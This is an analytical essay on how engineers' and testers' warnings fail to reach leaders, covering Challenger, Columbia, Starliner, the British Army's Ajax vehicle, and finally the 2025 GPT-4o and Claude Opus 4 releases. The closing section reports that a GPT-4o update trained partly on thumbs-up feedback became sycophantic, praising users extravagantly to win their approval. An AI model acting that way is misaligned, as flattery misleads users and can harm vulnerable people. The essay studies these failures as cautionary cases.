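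Two flights in 1985 alarmed some of the engineers. In January, after exceptionally cold weather in Florida, hot gas got past the primary rings in two field joints (engineers call this blow-by) and blackened the grease behind them. The engineers calculated that the rings had been at 53°F. In April, gas damaged both rings in a nozzle joint, which had a different design. Marshall responded with a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying, which Mulloy waived for six flights in a row.

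On 31 July Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, that the same failure in a field joint would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". Thiokol briefed NASA headquarters about the seals on 19 August. According to the Online Ethics Center, NASA decided to keep flying while engineers redesigned the joint, because waiting for the new design would have stopped flights for two years.

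### The teleconference

The warning of 27 January began when a Marshall manager asked Thiokol's representative, at about 1 p.m., whether the company was worried about the forecast. Robert Ebeling, who managed part of the booster programme in Utah, called the engineers together. They heard that the temperature might fall to 18°F overnight and agreed that this was far below anything they had data for. Ebeling telephoned Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, who arranged a conference call with Marshall.

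In a short first call at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon of the next day. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, took this as a recommendation to delay, but his superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol had only raised some questions that needed looking into. Lovingood advised Reinartz to alert Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme from Houston, but Reinartz did not do so.

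The main call began at 8:45 p.m. and linked engineers and managers in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Boisjoly compared the January 1985 flight with one in October 1985, when the rings were at 75°F. Both had blow-by, but the colder flight had far more, and its grease was jet black. Someone objected that the warm flight counted against his theory. When asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he couldn't, but that he knew the cold was "away from goodness". Lund then recommended not launching with the rings below 53°F, their lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

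George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Mulloy argued that Thiokol's data did not change the existing case for flying. He also objected to a new temperature rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and asked whether he would have to wait until April. He later testified that newspapers had quoted the April remark out of context, and that he doubted anyone outside the room in Florida had heard it.

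Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, first said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. He then asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the discussion lasted about half an hour. Jerald Mason, the senior executive in the room, said they needed to make a management decision. Thompson sketched the joint for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease. Each stopped when he saw that he was not persuading them. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the four managers then agreed to recommend launching.

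They gave two main reasons. In tests, a ring had sealed with 0.125 inches cut out of it, more than twice the worst erosion found in a field joint. The secondary ring was also in position to seal if the primary failed. But the second reason held only for the first fraction of a second, before the joint opened, and the engineers feared that cold would delay sealing past that point.

Kilminster read out the new recommendation at about 11 p.m. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly testified that he had already said everything he could, and that managers had a right to decide after hearing their engineers. In Florida, McDonald had urged Mulloy and Reinartz during the break to delay the launch. He told them he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a launch outside the motor's tested range.

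### Who never heard

The dispute did not reach the people in charge of the launch:

| Person | Position | What he knew before the launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lawrence Mulloy | Booster manager, Marshall | Took part in the dispute |
| Stanley Reinartz | Shuttle projects manager, Marshall | Took part, and decided not to pass it on |
| William Lucas | Director of Marshall, outside the launch chain | At 7 p.m., that Thiokol had a concern; at 5 a.m., that it had been resolved |
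| Arnold Aldrich | Shuttle programme manager, Houston | Nothing about the dispute |
| Gene Thomas | Launch director, Florida | Nothing about the dispute |
| Jesse Moore | Head of space flight, NASA headquarters | Nothing about the dispute |

Mulloy and Reinartz spoke to Aldrich at about 11:30 p.m., minutes after the teleconference ended. They told him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but they did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy later explained that NASA's list of launch criteria included the weather in the recovery area but not the temperature of the rings. He regarded the seals as a booster problem that his own level of management had solved. General Donald Kutyna, a member of the Presidential Commission, replied that if he had argued for two hours about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot.

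This was filtering, but few layers were involved. Reinartz confirmed that he personally had decided not to take the matter to Aldrich.

### Having to prove failure

Lund later testified about why he had changed his mind. For years Marshall had made Thiokol defend its claim that a motor was ready to fly. That evening, Lund said, "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol could not. He realized only several days later that the roles had switched. Boisjoly also felt that the company had to show beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe.

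Others remembered the evening differently. Hardy thought it was much like earlier reviews, Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason said Hardy's remark had not affected him much. The Presidential Commission nevertheless concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Lund's testimony is good evidence of why he changed his vote, whatever Marshall intended.

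The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is uncertain. Thiokol admitted in its final recommendation that its data were inconclusive. Under the usual rule that would have stopped the launch, but with the burden reversed it allowed the launch to proceed. The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the inquiry, pointed out to Boisjoly that no one could have proved all the seals would fail, because five of them didn't. OpenAI's 2026 rule is to pause unless someone shows that an alert is false, which puts the burden on those who want to continue.

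### The flights without damage

Boisjoly had no figures for the risk, but the record of earlier flights could have supplied some. Simonoff (1999) lists the temperature and the number of damaged field-joint rings for the 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA recovered. Seven of them had damage, at temperatures of 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. Looking only at these, it is hard to see a pattern, particularly since the coldest and the warmest each had two damaged rings. The picture changes once the 16 undamaged flights are included:

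| Temperature | Flights | Flights with damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 53 to 63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66 to 70°F | 10 | 2 |
| 72 to 81°F | 9 | 1 |

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, used logistic regression, a method for estimating how the probability of an event changes with some other quantity. If *p* is the chance of damage to any one of the six primary rings and *t* is the temperature in °F, the curve that best fits Simonoff's figures is

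log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 5.085 − 0.1156*t*.

This gives each ring a 3% chance of damage at 75°F and a 14% chance at 60°F. At 31°F, the temperature of Challenger's joints, the chance is 82%, or about five damaged rings out of six.

Most damaged rings still sealed their joints, so the chance of disaster was much lower than the chance of damage. Dalal and colleagues estimated the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure as at least 13% at 31°F, and at least 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F. These estimates are rough because they are based on 23 flights, and 31°F is 22 degrees below the coldest of those launches.

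Leak tests were another possible cause of the damage. Technicians tested each joint by pumping air between the rings, and from February 1984 they used a higher pressure. The air could blow holes in the putty that protected the rings, letting jets of hot gas through. All four cold flights came after the change, so the higher pressure might account for some of the apparent effect of cold. But in the Presidential Commission's records, 11 warmer flights also had their field joints tested at the higher pressure, and only two of them had damage in those joints. Cold therefore still seems to matter when the pressure is the same.

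If the estimates are about right, waiting for 60°F would have lowered the risk by about 11 percentage points. By the simple stopping rule, the wait was worthwhile unless it cost more than 11% of what NASA would lose in a disaster. A few days' delay would have cost far less than that. But a 13% chance of disaster still leaves an 87% chance of a safe flight, so even a perfect analysis could not have given Lund the proof he thought he needed.

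IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) argues that NASA's resistance to calculating risks contributed to the accident. It quotes Will Willoughby, the agency's former head of reliability, as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything."

### Edward Tufte and the engineers

In his book *Visual Explanations*, Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, blamed the engineers. None of the 13 charts they prepared for the teleconference plotted damage against temperature, and he calculated that the charts left out 92% of the temperature data. He wrote that nobody would have dared to launch with the right graph in front of them.

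Boisjoly and his co-authors replied that they did not have the data. The temperature of a ring depended on both the air temperature at launch and how long the shuttle had stood in the cold, and before the teleconference they knew it for only two earlier flights. According to the Online Ethics Center, Boisjoly had asked for the temperatures and other information in September 1985 and received none of it. *Case study*, from an online statistics textbook, says the engineers showed NASA a graph of only the damaged flights. That doesn't fit their account. The graph appears in the Presidential Commission's report beside one that includes the undamaged flights.

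The engineers also said that Tufte had plotted the wrong variable. He measured damage to the rings, mainly erosion, while they were worried about blow-by, because a ring may hold despite erosion but not if it never seals. Their complaint that he had mixed air temperatures with ring temperatures matters less, because the later table of joint temperatures shows much the same pattern.

The lack of data is a good answer to the charge of incompetence, but it doesn't show that a better graph would have made no difference. Marshall's managers asked Boisjoly for numbers, and he might have persuaded Lund, or at least Hardy, if he could have shown that all four flights below 66°F had suffered damage. But Lund had not needed such a graph to recommend against launching, and Hardy had said he would not overrule him. The engineers needed the graph only because their managers began looking for proof that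 the motor would fail.

### Bad decisions or normal ones?

The Presidential Commission concluded that the people who approved the launch lacked essential information, and with it would almost certainly have waited. It also criticised Marshall's tendency to keep serious problems to itself. Vaughan disputed much of this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that by following normal procedures for years, NASA's managers and engineers had come to accept a dangerous joint through a series of steps that each looked reasonable. In her account, the managers had not knowingly broken safety rules to keep to a schedule.

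Several facts support Vaughan. NASA headquarters knew about the seals by August 1985, so Marshall had not kept the basic problem secret. Boisjoly himself had accepted flights in normal temperatures, and one of his teleconference charts gave the reasons. Aldrich testified that ring erosion had stopped counting as an anomaly, so nobody logged it or sent it up for review. This helps to explain how the stack of readiness papers for Challenger, several inches thick, could omit the problem without anyone trying to hide it.

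The evidence from the night before the launch supports her account less well. Lund and Boisjoly both said that NASA's demands were the opposite of what they were used to, so habit cannot explain why the managers made them. Aldrich said that programme requirements called for critical problems to be reported to him and then to headquarters. Mulloy could argue that the rules did not oblige him to tell Aldrich, but a contractor's advice not to launch should have counted as a critical problem.

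Aldrich's response to another warning that same morning suggests what he might have done if he had known. Ice had formed all over the launch pad, and Rocco Petrone, who headed the Rockwell International division that built the shuttle orbiter, told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought it unsafe to launch. At the 9 a.m. meeting, the managers said they could not assure NASA that it was safe. Aldrich took this to mean a small extra risk that nobody could measure, and he went ahead with the launch.

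The ice played no part in the accident, and the Presidential Commission agreed that Rockwell had been ambiguous. But it also found that NASA had again seemed to want a contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe. The Commission should therefore have been less confident that better-informed leaders would have stopped the launch. Lund's first recommendation was much plainer than Rockwell's, and Lucas and Thomas both testified that they would have objected or waited had they known what the engineers thought, but they testified after seven people had died.

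Vaughan's account better explains why the shuttle was still flying with that joint in January 1986. The decision to launch in the cold had more to do with what a few managers did that night, including Reinartz's choice not to telephone Aldrich about it.

### Columbia and Starliner

NASA stopped shuttle flights for more than two and a half years, redesigned the joint and set up a new safety office. In *NASA, Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk*, Boisjoly complained that neither organisation had done enough to change its approach to risk.

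On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam fell from the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia during launch and struck the left wing. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day but could not tell how much damage it had done. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), they made three separate requests for pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked who needed the pictures, found nobody with a formal requirement for them, and ended the effort. Rodney Rocha, one of the engineers, wrote a strongly worded email protesting the refusal but did not send it. Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

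The Board found that the engineers had once again had to prove that a situation was unsafe, which they could hardly have done this time without the pictures they were asking for. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to see it mainly as a maintenance problem. Some of them also doubted that the crew could be saved if the wing had a hole in it. The Board, however, judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but possible. The pictures would have been an easy way to check for damage, so refusing them is hard to defend even if serious damage seemed unlikely.

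The reforms made after Challenger had not lasted, at least in the team managing Columbia's final flight. Eighty-seven shuttle missions returned safely between the two accidents, and the inquiries do not show how many warnings managers heeded in that time.

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station on its first crewed test. Helium leaked from its propulsion system, and five of its 28 manoeuvring thrusters cut out on the approach. Boeing argued that the capsule could bring the crew home safely, but NASA's engineers were not sure they understood the thrusters, and in August the agency decided to send Starliner back without a crew. NASA's administrator, Bill Nelson, referred to the two lost shuttles when he announced the decision. The capsule landed safely in September, so the astronauts would probably have survived the trip, but that doesn't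 make the decision a mistake.

In February 2026 NASA published the findings of its investigation into Starliner's crewed flight and classed the flight as a Type A mishap, the agency's most serious category. The spacecraft's thrusters had malfunctioned on earlier uncrewed flights, and engineers had sometimes applied a fix or accepted the fault as unexplained before finding its cause. The investigators also found that NASA's desire for two companies that could carry astronauts had influenced technical decisions, and that arguments over how to bring the crew home had become unprofessional. Jared Isaacman, the head of NASA, said that the failures of leadership and decision-making troubled him more than the faulty hardware.

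## The British Army's Ajax vehicle: injured trial crews and assurances to ministers

Ajax is a family of tracked armoured vehicles that the British Army ordered to replace reconnaissance vehicles more than 40 years old. Soldiers testing it complained of excessive vibration in late 2019, and some later reported swollen joints, ringing in the ears and hearing loss. The Army kept putting crews in the vehicles until November 2020, apart from a break during the first Covid lockdown. Unlike Challenger's engineers, who had one evening to stop a launch, the Army was at peace and could have paused its trials at any time.

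General Dynamics UK, the British arm of an American defence company, won the design contract in 2010 and builds the vehicles at Merthyr Tydfil in south Wales. In 2014, before the design was finished, the Ministry of Defence ordered 589 vehicles in six versions, including a turreted scout (also called Ajax) and a troop carrier called Ares. Forces News valued the contract at up to £5.5 billion. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Ajax Noise and Vibration Review* (2021), ordering early secured £600 million in savings and a £125 million discount. But the design work fell behind, and production went ahead without it. Gareth Davies, the head of the National Audit Office, called the whole approach "flawed from the start" in the office's report, *The Ajax programme*.

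David King, the ministry's director of health and safety, led the 2021 review. *Report of the Armoured Cavalry Programme (Ajax) Lessons Learned Review*, by the barrister Sheldon (2023), then examined why bad news had not reached senior people between late 2018 and mid-2021. Neither man set out to blame individuals, and Sheldon did not judge the manufacturer's conduct.

Most of the soldiers who drove the vehicles belonged to the Armoured Trials and Development Unit at Bovington. The ministry's purchasing agency, Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S), managed the contract and judged whether the vehicles were safe enough to test. It took advice from Dstl, the ministry's science laboratory. The Army's senior responsible owner answered for the whole programme but had little control over the contract.

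### A calculator in place of instruments

Dstl had doubted since 2014 whether the vehicles could meet the legal limits on vibration. In December 2018, after soldiers felt sick during the manufacturer's trials, DE&S said in a safety notice that the design would eventually have to change. Until then, crews were to use a calculator supplied by General Dynamics to work out how long they could safely stay aboard. The Ministry of Defence review found no evidence of any engineering fix while soldiers were being exposed.

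The calculator relied on a small set of data, mostly from the manufacturer. It also left out the extra noise soldiers heard because their headsets worked poorly with the vehicle's communications equipment. Even a small error of this kind matters, because every ten-decibel increase means ten times as much sound energy. The legal limit on noise at the ear is 87 decibels, averaged over an eight-hour day. Noise inside the vehicles peaked at about 117 decibels, a level at which a soldier with no protection would reach the daily limit in about 30 seconds.

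If a headset cuts the noise by 25 decibels, the soldier could safely stay aboard for about two and a half hours. If it cuts the noise by only 20, the safe time is 48 minutes. These times assume the vehicle is always at its loudest, so they are too short for ordinary driving. But at any noise level, overestimating the headset's protection by five decibels would make the calculator allow about three times as long as it should.

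The trials unit rehearsed its first missions in Ares vehicles in late 2019, and vibration exceeded the legal limit on each of the first three days. The unit asked for measuring instruments on every vehicle and a rapid engineering fix. It warned in one message that the Army would "knowingly expose soldiers to what we believe to be excessive vibration". On 11 December General Dynamics agreed that the vehicles needed instruments, but King's team found no evidence that the company installed any.

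In January 2020 Dstl warned DE&S that the calculator might be giving figures that were too low. In February the trials unit's commanding officer advised against starting the formal trials, calling it "unethical" to rely on the manufacturer's unverified data. He later accepted an arrangement under which crews could stop if they felt symptoms, and the trials began on 9 March. Waiting for symptoms was a poor safeguard because hearing can deteriorate before anyone notices, although his superiors could fairly say that he had agreed to it.

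Covid stopped the trials two weeks later, and they resumed on 22 June. In July five soldiers went to the medical centre with possible vibration symptoms, and in August three went with possible hearing loss. DE&S limited the time crews could spend in a moving vehicle and hired the Royal Navy's Institute of Naval Medicine to take the measurements the trials unit had wanted since December. In its first findings, on 10 September, the institute suggested cutting the top speed from 30 to 20 kilometres an hour, but nobody did. Eight days later Dstl reported an error in the calculator, which meant that crews had heard far more noise than anyone had thought.

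The Army agreed on 24 September to postpone the next stage of the trials, but the Household Cavalry, the first regiment due to receive the vehicles, trained in them until 6 November. DE&S banned all driving on 9 November, after further tests showed that the newer production vehicles were also too noisy. Trials resumed in early 2021 with stricter hearing protection, and more soldiers reported symptoms. The Army stopped the trials on 25 June, after measurements at Millbrook, an independent proving ground.

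DE&S and the Army responded to the early warnings by asking for more data, but they left soldiers in the vehicles while they waited for it.

By 9 December 2021 the ministry had identified 310 people whom Ajax had exposed to noise and vibration:

| Outcome | People |
| --- | --- |
| Back on duty with no effect on health | 238 |
| Still under specialist outpatient care | 17 |
| Advised to limit exposure to noise in the long term | 11 |
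| Discharged, some for reasons related to hearing loss | 4 |
| Declined assessment or had not yet attended | 40 |

Seven of the 11 people with long-term restrictions had hearing problems before they worked on Ajax, and the other four developed them while working on it. The ministry had not established that Ajax caused any of this hearing loss, but thought it might have contributed. The ministry had not discharged anyone because of vibration.

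### Where the warnings went

The trials unit's spreadsheet listed 75 cases of symptoms or possible injury between June 2020 and June 2021. The Army's central reporting cell had received reports of only 12 by November 2020. General Dynamics' crews insisted they had noticed no such problems, so DE&S had contradictory accounts from two sets of drivers. Instruments in the vehicles could have shown which account was right.

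The scientists' warnings were easy to miss among their other concerns. In January 2020 Dstl's quarterly report to DE&S listed 144 unresolved problems and rated 73 of them, including vibration, as severe. Members of the project team thought Dstl was being perfectionist and behaving as if it held a "red card", when its job was only to advise. Dstl did not send these reports to the senior responsible owner or the Army's safety advisers, and DE&S discouraged it from taking technical concerns directly to those advisers.

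In December 2019 Dstl's team asked its division head to consider withdrawing from the project. He decided that the team could do more good by staying, and DE&S never heard about the discussion. His decision was reasonable, but a threat to leave might have got more attention than adding a 145th item to the list.

The Army's safety advisers shared many of these worries. In September 2019 they wrote a brief stating that Ajax was "NOT DEMONSTRABLY SAFE", though it didn't mention noise or vibration. The general in charge of the Army's equipment capability, who was responsible for safety in the trials, did not receive it. The following March the advisers went outside their chain of command to the Defence Safety Authority, the ministry's internal regulator. Its staff issued a report in May called "Serious Safety Concerns with AJAX", then withdrew it within days because of doubts about the evidence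 and a lack of consultation. Sheldon says officials still discussed its contents at meetings over the next two months. According to a summary given to the House of Lords (Parallel Parliament, 2021), neither the regulator nor the project team pursued the report.

The commanding officer of the trials unit could raise concerns with the same general through two channels. His ordinary chain of command went through another senior officer, while the formal safety chain, which the Army calls duty holding, went directly to the general. He sent his February 2020 objection up the chain of command, where officers thought it wasn't their job to pass on a matter that belonged to the safety chain. The general said he first learned of the noise and vibration problems that September. The commanding officer did not formally use the safety chain until June 2021, nine days before the Army stopped all driving.

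Nobody told the minister for defence procurement until 9 November 2020, about a year after crews first complained. DE&S then described the noise as a late discovery. In a sense, the ministry's head office had known much longer, because quarterly reports from 2018 to April 2020 mentioned doubts about whether the vehicles could meet the law on noise and vibration. Those doubts were one of eight uncertainties listed under a single risk. General Kemball's warning about river steamers was attached to a list of boats and had reached London in much the same way.

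### "Challenging" but "achievable"

Officials treated July 2020 as an "immovable" date for initial operating capability, the point at which the Army can first send a squadron of the vehicles on operations. When the ministry and General Dynamics finished renegotiating the contract in December 2018, DE&S already expected to be 15 months late. The Army kept the date but lowered the requirement to fewer, less capable vehicles.

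On 2 October 2019 the senior responsible owner asked DE&S's director of land equipment whether he should tell head office that "we will not be able to deliver" the 27 turreted vehicles in time. The director replied that "will not" was the wrong verb. He suggested saying that delivery was challenging and at risk but still achievable, and most of this wording went into the next quarterly report. The people closest to the work were much gloomier than the reports:

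| Date | View of people close to the work | What more senior people reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2019 | A 30% chance of meeting the July 2020 date, even with more resources | The date "can still be met" |
| September to October 2019 | A 10% chance | "Challenging but remains achievable" |
| January to February 2020 | Eight of 11 critical milestones missed; 27 vehicles due and none formally delivered | The programme "was just about there" |
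| 2020 to April 2021 | One project manager expected the full fleet to be ready in about 2030 | Amber/Green, the second-best rating, for full capability in 2025 |

The 30% and 10% estimates came from the Army's programme director, who had worked on Ajax since 2016 and reported to the senior responsible owner. The owner had taken over in April 2019, was also running two other major programmes, and thought DE&S was better placed to judge. He later told the programme director, "I've been hearing you, but I haven't been listening". The only formal brief ministers received on Ajax in 2019 repeated the optimistic wording from July.

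On 28 February 2020 the ministry's director general of finance asked what evidence supported the claim that the programme was nearly there. The senior responsible owner couldn't satisfy her, and she concluded that it would miss July. Her questions, from outside the project, had achieved more than the programme director's two warnings. DE&S then spent months working out a new date of June 2021, which the ministry also missed (National Audit Office, 2022).

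The schedule also affected safety. In December 2019, 13 months late, DE&S and General Dynamics signed the 20th version of the safety case for the first vehicles. They acknowledged in it that the evidence did not yet show that the design was safe, and relied on restrictions to protect the crews. DE&S staff told Sheldon that they had felt "a massive pressure to move the programme on", but also that every leader had insisted on never compromising safety. Land vehicles, unlike aircraft and ships, needed no independent certificate. The trials unit was also part of the Army, which wanted the vehicles, whereas the Pentagon has a separate office to oversee weapons tests.

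People who work with armoured vehicles expect them to be loud and rough. King concluded that the Army had not believed it was harming anyone, especially through vibration, because it tacitly expected soldiers to put up with these conditions. One witness compared the trials crews to test pilots. The Army's attitude resembles the normalisation of deviance at NASA, except that the Army considered discomfort normal before Ajax had any track record. The director of land equipment also saw delays as normal, describing the state of the programme in September 2019 as "normal stuff in a hairy scary project".

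### Concealment or poor escalation

Sheldon found no evidence of misconduct. He blamed errors of judgement, optimism, rivalry between organisations and a "leave it with me" attitude, in which people tried to solve problems themselves and saw reporting them to superiors as a failure. They were particularly reluctant to report noise and vibration until they understood the problem and could prove it. He thought senior people should have heard about it sooner, even if they did not yet need to act.

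The evidence mostly supports him. Hathaway in Mesopotamia and Göring in Germany had both given assurances that contradicted what they knew. In the Ajax programme, by contrast, the people who wrote to ministers were usually not the pessimists, and they seem to have believed what they wrote. The director of land equipment is a harder case because he was more optimistic than his own project team. Sheldon could not establish why, because the director declined to speak to him.

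The reports were inaccurate, though written in good faith. Sheldon found that they regularly made progress look better than it was and left out dissenting views, and that evidence to parliamentary committees did the same.

### Declared ready, then withdrawn

The ministry made several changes. In October 2021 it appointed a full-time senior responsible owner, David Marsh. Markson (2023), in *MoD creates more routes for officials to raise safety concerns following review*, reported that the ministry had completed half of Sheldon's recommendations. The vehicles seemed to have improved too. In January 2023 the ministry's top civil servant told MPs that engineers had found a "workable solution" to the noise and vibration, and the trade magazine European Security & Defence later published *Ajax problems solved and lessons learned* (2024).

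In November 2025 the defence minister Luke Pollard approved initial operating capability for Ajax on the advice of senior officials. Within weeks, 35 people in 23 vehicles fell ill during Titan Storm, an exercise on Salisbury Plain, according to Ward's *Army blames soldiers' 'user error' after Ajax crews left vomiting and shaking*. Portal Obronny's *Ajax nie był bezpieczny?* says that some had reportedly spent 10 to 15 hours aboard. By January, 25 of the 35 were back on duty, eight were still under observation, and doctors had decided that the other two had symptoms unrelated to Ajax.

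Pollard suspended training, and in December he halted all trials after another soldier reported symptoms. He said senior officials had assured him before the announcement that Ajax was unequivocally safe. A review for ministers found that the papers they had received called the vehicle safe but did not reflect the "full breadth" of the risks. On 22 January 2026, *'Angry is an understatement'* (Markson, 2026) reported that Pollard had withdrawn the vehicle's operating capability and that the senior responsible owner had lost his post. John Healey, the Defence Secretary, told MPs he was furious that officials had withheld relevant facts, according to Portal Obronny's *Program Ajax na krawędzi*.

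### Blaming use and maintenance

That spring Lieutenant General Anna-Lee Reilly of DE&S told the Public Accounts Committee that an Army investigation had found no inherent fault in Ajax. She said that soldiers had not operated or maintained the vehicles to specification. Track tension changes on a long cross-country drive, and crews might in future have to check it at every stop. She didn't accuse anyone of deliberately ignoring instructions, but her explanation resembled the one given to submarine captains and to soldiers whose M16s had jammed.

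The investigators' findings, which Pollard summarised for Parliament on 28 April, were less favourable to the vehicle than Reilly's account. They found "no single causal mechanism", according to Shephard's *UK plans to adopt “phased approach to restarting” British Army Ajax programme*. Auto motor und sport's *Britische Armee* lists loose engine bolts, poor track tension, faulty headsets, possible carbon monoxide, cold weather and differences in training among the causes they considered. Several faults can combine to make people ill, as the Mark 14's faults combined to waste torpedoes, so the lack of a single cause doesn't rule out a design fault. The committee also doubted that Ajax was fit for purpose, and its chairman asked how crews were supposed to check their tracks during a battle.

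General Dynamics says it remains confident in Ajax and that soldiers' safety is its highest priority. In 2021 it and the ministry disputed who was responsible for the noise and vibration. The ministry had supplied the headsets, but the contract made General Dynamics responsible for fitting them into the system. In April the ministry decided to start accepting vehicles from the company again and to resume their use in phases. Yeni Akit's *Altay Tankı gümbür gümbür gelirken ünlü tank projesinde kriz patladı* says General Dynamics is now running a programme to improve quality and must report to Pollard every 30 days.

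Later in 2026, Pollard published a further review, by Jonathan Simcock, a former head of the government's projects watchdog. According to LBC's *Troubled Ajax Army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds*, Simcock found "a plethora of design and build-quality issues" and concluded that the ministry had declared Ajax ready too early. These findings make it hard to blame the illnesses mainly on how soldiers used the vehicles. Simcock also found that leaders had often disregarded staff who raised concerns. Nation.Cymru's *Troubled Ajax army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds* reports that some of the soldiers who tested Ajax felt the Army had used them as "crash test dummies". Lieutenant General Zac Stenning, the commander of land forces, admitted that "we did not listen well enough".

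Pollard kept the programme and added £2.2 billion for maintenance and support, bringing its total cost to £8.5 billion. He said Simcock had found no evidence that leaders knowingly hid safety concerns from ministers, according to UA.News' *Britain increases Ajax program funding by $2.9 billion*. Simcock blamed excessive optimism and poor communication, much as Sheldon had three years earlier.

Newsbomb's *Τι αποκαλύπτει νέα έκθεση-κόλαφος για τα βρετανικά τεθωρακισμένα οχήματα Ajax* adds that the land forces commander had told the ministry and the Army that Ajax was not ready, but that the announcement went ahead without his approval. If so, better ways for soldiers to report problems would not have been enough, because the ministry also overrode the general who commanded them.

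## Two AI release decisions in spring 2025: GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4

People who test an AI model before its release may have only some transcripts and a feeling that something is wrong, whereas the soldiers who tested Ajax could point to swollen joints and ringing ears. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, although some of its testers thought the new version felt wrong. In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 after an outside evaluator had advised against deploying an early version. Most of what is known about both decisions comes from the two companies.

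### How a company checks a model

A language model first learns from a large body of text. The company then scores the model's answers to many questions and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores combine several "reward signals", which might reflect whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the GPT-4o update, describes this training and the checks that follow it.

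Automated tests score a model's answers to a fixed set of questions. They are easy to repeat on every new version, but they find only the faults that somebody thought to test for. Expert testers also spend time talking to the model. OpenAI calls this a "vibe check" and uses it to catch problems that the automated tests miss, but the testers' impressions are hard to weigh against a score.

In an A/B test, the company gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their ratings and habits with those of people using the old one. This shows what users like, which may not be what is good for them. Some companies also hire outside evaluators, who design their own tests but usually know less about the model than the staff who built it.

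Only some of these checks could stop a release. OpenAI's safety tests could, but they mostly concerned malicious users, such as someone seeking help with a cyberattack. OpenAI also tested for deception and made-up facts, but mainly to track its progress over time.

### The version that users preferred

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy in an AI model as single-mindedly pursuing human approval, often through flattery or easy agreement. OpenAI had recently said ChatGPT should avoid sycophancy, but its pre-release checks included no test for it.

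For the April update, engineers added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. They also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it more recent data. Each change had looked useful on its own, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. They report that engineers made many candidate versions of GPT-4o and narrowed them down to a handful. One of these, known internally as HH, did best in the A/B tests. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day.

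Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then carried out its vibe check. One member told the reporters that HH had felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI also reported that some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off". Its leaders had to weigh these impressions against good results in the automated tests and the A/B tests. They launched the update because users had liked it, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

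The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both may be true if the testers discussed sycophancy among themselves but didn't name it in their formal feedback. OpenAI has a reason to describe the warning as vague, and its former employees may have reasons to describe it as clear. Either way, the warning reached the decision-makers, so this was the deaf effect, not filtering.

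### Why the good numbers were weak evidence

OpenAI's leaders had a reasonable case for trusting the numbers. The testers were few, they judged by taste, and they had not identified any particular harm. OpenAI's post doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be fine. If that had happened often, their unease about HH was weak evidence of a problem.

But the A/B test could not have settled this question, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then used their approval to check the result. The Navy had made a similar mistake when it checked the Mark 14 torpedo's depth with a recorder that had the same error as the torpedo.

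A flattering model might even do better in an A/B test than a sound one. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 5% of updates make a model seriously sycophantic, and that 90% of those updates do well in A/B tests, compared with 70% of the others. A good result then raises the probability that an update is sycophantic from 5% to about 6%. If testers are twice as likely to say a model feels off when it is sycophantic, that remark raises the probability further, to about 12%. A vague impression can therefore be better evidence of a problem than a clear result from a test that measures something else.

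OpenAI had other reasons to worry. In March Sam Altman, its chief executive, received many puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. He forwarded the emails to colleagues and asked them to investigate. The previous autumn, OpenAI and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The finding should have made daily use a less reassuring measure of success, even though unhappy people may simply use chatbots more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company began to put this evidence together only after the update had failed.

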